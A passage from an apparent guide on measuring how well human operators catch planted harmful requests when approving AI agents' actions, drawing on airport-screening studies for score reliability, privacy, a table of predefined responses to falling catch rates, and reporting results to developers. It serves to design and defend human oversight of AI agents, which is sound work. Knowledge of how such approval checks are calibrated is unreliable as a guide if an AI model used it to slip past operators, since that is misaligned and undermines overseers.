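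Individual scores need a lot of data to be fair. At the European airport, a screener needed 214 planted images on average before 80% of the variation between scores reflected real differences rather than luck. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% when a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. At two cases per working day, the engineer would need more than five months to reach 214. Even then, if she worked evenings with four agents and a colleague worked mornings with one, the difference between their scores would partly reflect their schedules.

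The safest arrangement is to report results by team, shift and number of agents, and to show each operator's results only to that operator. Employers should agree with staff beforehand on who can see the data and when it will be deleted. Some jobs may justify individual assessment, as airport screening does, but employers should then collect enough cases and compare people under similar loads.

### Acting on the results

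The developer should decide what each result will trigger before seeing any data, because it is easy to explain away a bad figure afterwards. For the engineer's agents, the rules could be:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A participant approves a harmful request in the validation test | Find the cause, change the design if that could prevent the error, and retest the affected tasks |
| One operator misses one planted case | Tell her at once and offer a break; don't record it as poor performance |
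| A team's catch rate falls by ten points between periods of about 200 cases | Reduce prompts or agents per person straight away, then look for the cause |
| The catch rate is low from the start | Stop relying on approval for serious harm, and block the action or limit the agent's access |
| Operators catch nearly every planted case | Replace the easiest cases before concluding that oversight works |
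| Operators refuse many more harmless requests | Check whether the prompts have become unclear or staff fear being penalised for misses |
| A real incident or near miss reveals a new error | Block the action for now and add the error to the risk analysis |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case could trigger a break, rotation or retraining. A break disrupts little, so one miss is enough to justify it. Retraining after one miss makes less sense, because even an operator who catches 90% of planted cases will sometimes miss one.

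The rule about easy cases comes from airport screening, where Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the images when average scores approach 90%, starting with those that screeners nearly always catch. Otherwise the scores bunch near the top and no longer separate good screeners from very good ones. But a developer who changes the cases can't compare the new catch rate directly with the old one, so some cases should stay the same before and after the change.

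The results also have to reach someone who can change the product. GAO found that some American airports had not sent their planted-image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. GAO says this limited what the agency could learn from the results. With an AI product, the employer often holds the results while the developer controls the prompts. Their contract should therefore state which results the employer passes on, with names removed, and how soon the developer must update the risk analysis when a catch rate falls.
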